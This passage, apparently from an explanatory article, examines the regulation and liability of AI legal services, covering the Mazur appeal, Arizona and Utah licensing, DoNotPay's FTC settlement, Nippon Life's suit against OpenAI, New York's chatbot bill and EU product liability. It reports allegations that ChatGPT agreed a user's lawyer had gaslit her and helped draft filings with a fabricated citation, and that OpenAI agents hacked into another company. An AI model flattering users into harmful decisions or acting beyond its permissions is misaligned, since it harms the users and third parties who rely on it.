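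The Court of Appeal rejected the distinction on 31 March 2026. It held that an unauthorised person may carry out any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised person, who remains responsible for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that the authorised person is then, in law, the one conducting the litigation. *Mazur in the Court of Appeal* notes that the judges relied on authorities going back to 1883 that accept delegation to clerks. How closely the solicitor must supervise depends on the work. According to Local Government Lawyer, some steps need approval in advance, while regular meetings and sampling may be enough for routine matters.

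The case was about people, but it matters to firms like Garfield. Before the appeal, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, warned that nobody could be certain whether AI may take key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person took them (Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*). Young wasn't worried, arguing that software isn't a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so can't conduct litigation (Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*).

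That protects the software, but somebody must still be conducting the case. After the appeal, that is most obviously the solicitor who supervises the system, as long as the supervision is real. The law firm Beale & Co expects disputes about unauthorised people who were effectively working autonomously, and an agent that runs hundreds of claims no solicitor reads would be open to the same challenge. In June the SRA replaced its nine-page supervision guidance with a 24-page version that accepts delegation under proper supervision (Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*).

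The reserved area is also small. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* limits it to formal steps in court proceedings. Writing a will isn't reserved, so a company with no lawyers can sell an English client an AI-drafted will without needing permission or carrying the insurance that a solicitors' firm must have.

### Arizona, Utah and fixed-price firms

Most American states let only lawyers own any part of a law firm, so outside investors cannot set up a business like Garfield there. Arizona dropped that rule in January 2021. Its Supreme Court now licenses *alternative business structures*, which non-lawyers may own. Licensed people must still do the legal work, and a designated lawyer must oversee compliance with the rules. More than 100 businesses had a licence by 2025.

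Utah went further in principle. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a monitored trial in which it can let companies provide legal services through software or people without law licences. The companies report data on harm to consumers, and riskier services face closer monitoring. The court later tightened the entry requirements, and only about a dozen companies remained by 2025.

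In other states, start-ups commonly split into a law firm owned by lawyers, which serves clients, and a separate company owned by investors, which supplies the firm with software and staff. Firms built around AI often charge a fixed price for each document and have a lawyer review it, as Crosby does with commercial contracts. Clients of a split business have reason to check which company signs the engagement letter. A malpractice claim lies against the law firm, which may own little besides its insurance policy, while the investors' money is in the software company.

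| Provider | Who does the legal work | Whom an injured client can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield AI | Software, under solicitors' supervision | The firm, backed by compulsory insurance; the SRA can discipline its solicitors |
| Arizona licensed business | Lawyers, often using software | The business and its lawyers |
| Utah sandbox company | Lawyers, other people or software, as the court allows | The company; the court can also withdraw permission |
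| Fixed-price AI firm | Software, then a lawyer | The law firm and its lawyers |
| General chatbot | Software alone | The maker, within its terms of use |

### Does a chatbot practise law?

American states can punish *unauthorised practice of law*, meaning legal work by someone without a licence. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that Illinois's Supreme Court relied on an early version of the rule in 1841, when it rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. The judges said the restriction protected the client against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

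Chatbots don't fit neatly into the rules on who is practising law. Publishing general legal information isn't practising law. In 1967 New York's highest court refused to ban *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestselling book of forms by a non-lawyer, because selling a book isn't advising a particular reader. A person who applies the law to someone else's problem is plainly practising. A chatbot applies the law to one user's problem, but nobody at the company reads the question.

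In 1999, a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that completed legal forms from a user's answers, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), the Second Circuit reasoned that a person doing tasks a machine could perform entirely isn't practising law. Read literally, that reasoning would reduce the work reserved for lawyers every time AI improved.

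Even a successful case may not help an injured user, because the usual remedies are an order to stop or a punishment for contempt.

### DoNotPay

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising, so it didn't have to settle whether the company's chatbot was practising law without a licence. DoNotPay sold a subscription service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features.

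The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

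The order leaves DoNotPay free to sell legal documents. It also sets no precedent against a company that describes its chatbot as a research aid. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, had earlier sued DoNotPay over the same advertising, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm couldn't show it had been harmed.

### Nippon Life against OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America can at least show a financial loss. Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from the insurer through her employer and sued when the payments stopped. She settled in January 2024 and gave up all related claims. A year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case. According to the insurer, she uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had gaslit her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The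 judge refused, and she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. Kalish reports an allegation that she used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in all, and that they included a fabricated citation.

Nippon Life (2026) filed a complaint in Chicago on 4 March 2026 accusing OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and aiding her abuse of the court process. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

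OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with its help, and that the judge in her own case should deal with any bad arguments (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). Kalish complains that this is inconsistent with OpenAI's praise of ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions are compatible, since a legal textbook also widens access without practising law, but ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can read a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer and tell her what to think of it.

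Nippon Life replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. That is a good answer on the licensing claim, because a company is a legal person even if its software isn't. Young's argument for Garfield has the same form as OpenAI's, but Garfield's software, unlike ChatGPT, has licensed solicitors who are accountable for it.

Nippon Life may still have chosen the wrong statute. It sued under the Illinois law that licenses individual lawyers, but Kalish considers a separate 1917 law, which bars corporations from providing legal services, the obvious fit. Illinois courts define legal practice very broadly, to include preparing legal documents and "all advice to clients" on legal matters, but it is harder to say whether a ChatGPT user is anyone's client.

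The other claims look weaker. To win on the broken settlement, Nippon Life has to prove that OpenAI knew about the agreement and intended Dela Torre to breach it. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew from what she typed, and that it programmed ChatGPT to keep users engaged. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's description of its own AI agents as "hyperfocused" during a separate incident in which they hacked into another company. None of that comes close to showing that OpenAI intended to undo this disability settlement.

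The case was still pending when Kalish's article appeared on 9 October 2026. The plaintiff, Nippon Life, is the opponent of the user, Dela Torre. Whatever the outcome, Dela Torre would face obstacles in suing OpenAI that Nippon Life doesn't, because she accepted OpenAI's terms and Nippon Life never did.

### New York's bill

Some state legislators want to give users their own right to sue. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would make companies liable for damage that chatbots cause while "impersonating" licensed professionals. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* reports that a Senate committee voted for the bill on 4 March 2026, the day Nippon Life sued, and places it in a wider trend of state chatbot laws. Some of these laws deal with healthcare, such as California's, which forbids AI systems to imply that they hold a healthcare licence.

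Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* describes a bill covering "substantive" answers that would amount to unauthorised practice if a person gave them. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. Only the business that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable, not a developer that merely licenses its model to that business. OpenAI could therefore be liable for ChatGPT's answers, but not for those of a tenants' helpline that a start-up had built on an OpenAI model.

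The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backs the bill in the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot with a made-up bar number is a real problem, but objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and practice begins. The objection is sound, because a chatbot that tells a tenant she usually has three years to sue may already have given a "substantive" response, and a cautious company would program it to say nothing. Users would also have to prove that the answer caused their loss, as malpractice clients do.

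The Senate has since amended the bill, and the Senate website lists it in the Rules Committee. The legislature's two-year term ends this month, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, legislators will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Suing the maker of the model

Without a special law, an injured user has to start with the contract. Software makers commonly supply their products "as is", promise nothing about accuracy and cap what they will pay. OpenAI's consumer terms have set the cap at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Under that cap, a user who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of a $500,000 loss. OpenAI also told the court in Chicago that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

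Courts don't enforce every such clause. Many American states won't let a company limit its liability for fraud or gross negligence, and consumer law in England and the EU overrides unfair terms. Large law firms can negotiate a higher liability cap or a promise about accuracy, but a two-lawyer practice usually has to accept the standard terms.

If the bakery's law firm bought the subscription, the bakery has no contract with the maker. No liability cap binds it, but under the *economic loss rule*, courts generally refuse negligence claims for financial loss alone. The owner could sue the maker of a faulty device that burned down the bakery, but if a drafting tool omits an adverse ruling, she has lost only money. Courts worry that one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money, and they prefer to let businesses allocate such risks by contract.

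People who take responsibility for advice are an exception, which is partly why clients can sue lawyers. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), England's highest court accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to an advertising agency that relied on the bank's reference for a customer. The agency still lost, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A chatbot's disclaimer could work in much the same way. American courts allow similar claims for negligent misrepresentation, but how those claims apply to a chatbot's maker is unsettled.

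A firm that compensates the bakery and then sues its software supplier must also contend with its own duty to check. The supplier will point out that any competent lawyer would have looked up *Harlow Bakeries*, and that Rule 11 required it. In many states a court could divide the fault between them, subject to the cap, but clearer rules on lawyers' duty to verify also give the supplier a better defence.

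### What the EU's directive leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. Judges may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive won't help the bakery because it compensates only people, not companies. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Lost earnings count if they result from an injury, but purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The bakery's owner might have a claim if a defective AI agent wiped her family photographs, but if it lost her a lawsuit, she would have to rely on contract or on her country's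 general law of negligence.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law. In 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal.

### Should makers pay for some of the errors?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For invented citations, that is often the maker of the tool. If lawyers use one tool to write 100,000 briefs a year and spend half an hour looking up the cases in each, at $400 an hour, they spend $20 million a year. The maker could build the same lookup into the tool once, probably for a small fraction of that. This would help people without lawyers most, because many of them don't know they need to check the cases.

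In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon, a managing attorney at a California appeals court, fears that if nobody is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession". Someone whose claim was ruined will care more about whether anyone will pay for the loss.

There are good reasons to be cautious about making the software company liable. A lawyer who knows the company will pay for mistakes has less reason to check the cited cases. The company also can't tell how much is at stake, since the same $20 subscription may produce a thank-you letter or a $5 million lease. If it had to insure every answer, it might raise its price or refuse legal questions, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. A "defect" is also hard to define, because a tool that invents one citation in a thousand may be more reliable than a tired junior lawyer.

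Most of these objections are weaker if liability covers only errors that a program can check. The law could require a maker that sells a drafting tool to lawyers to guarantee, regardless of its standard terms, that each cited case exists and contains the quoted words. This check would need care, because free databases lack some genuine decisions. The lawyer would remain responsible for deciding what those cases mean, finding the ones the tool missed, and asking the owner when she first complained about the roof.
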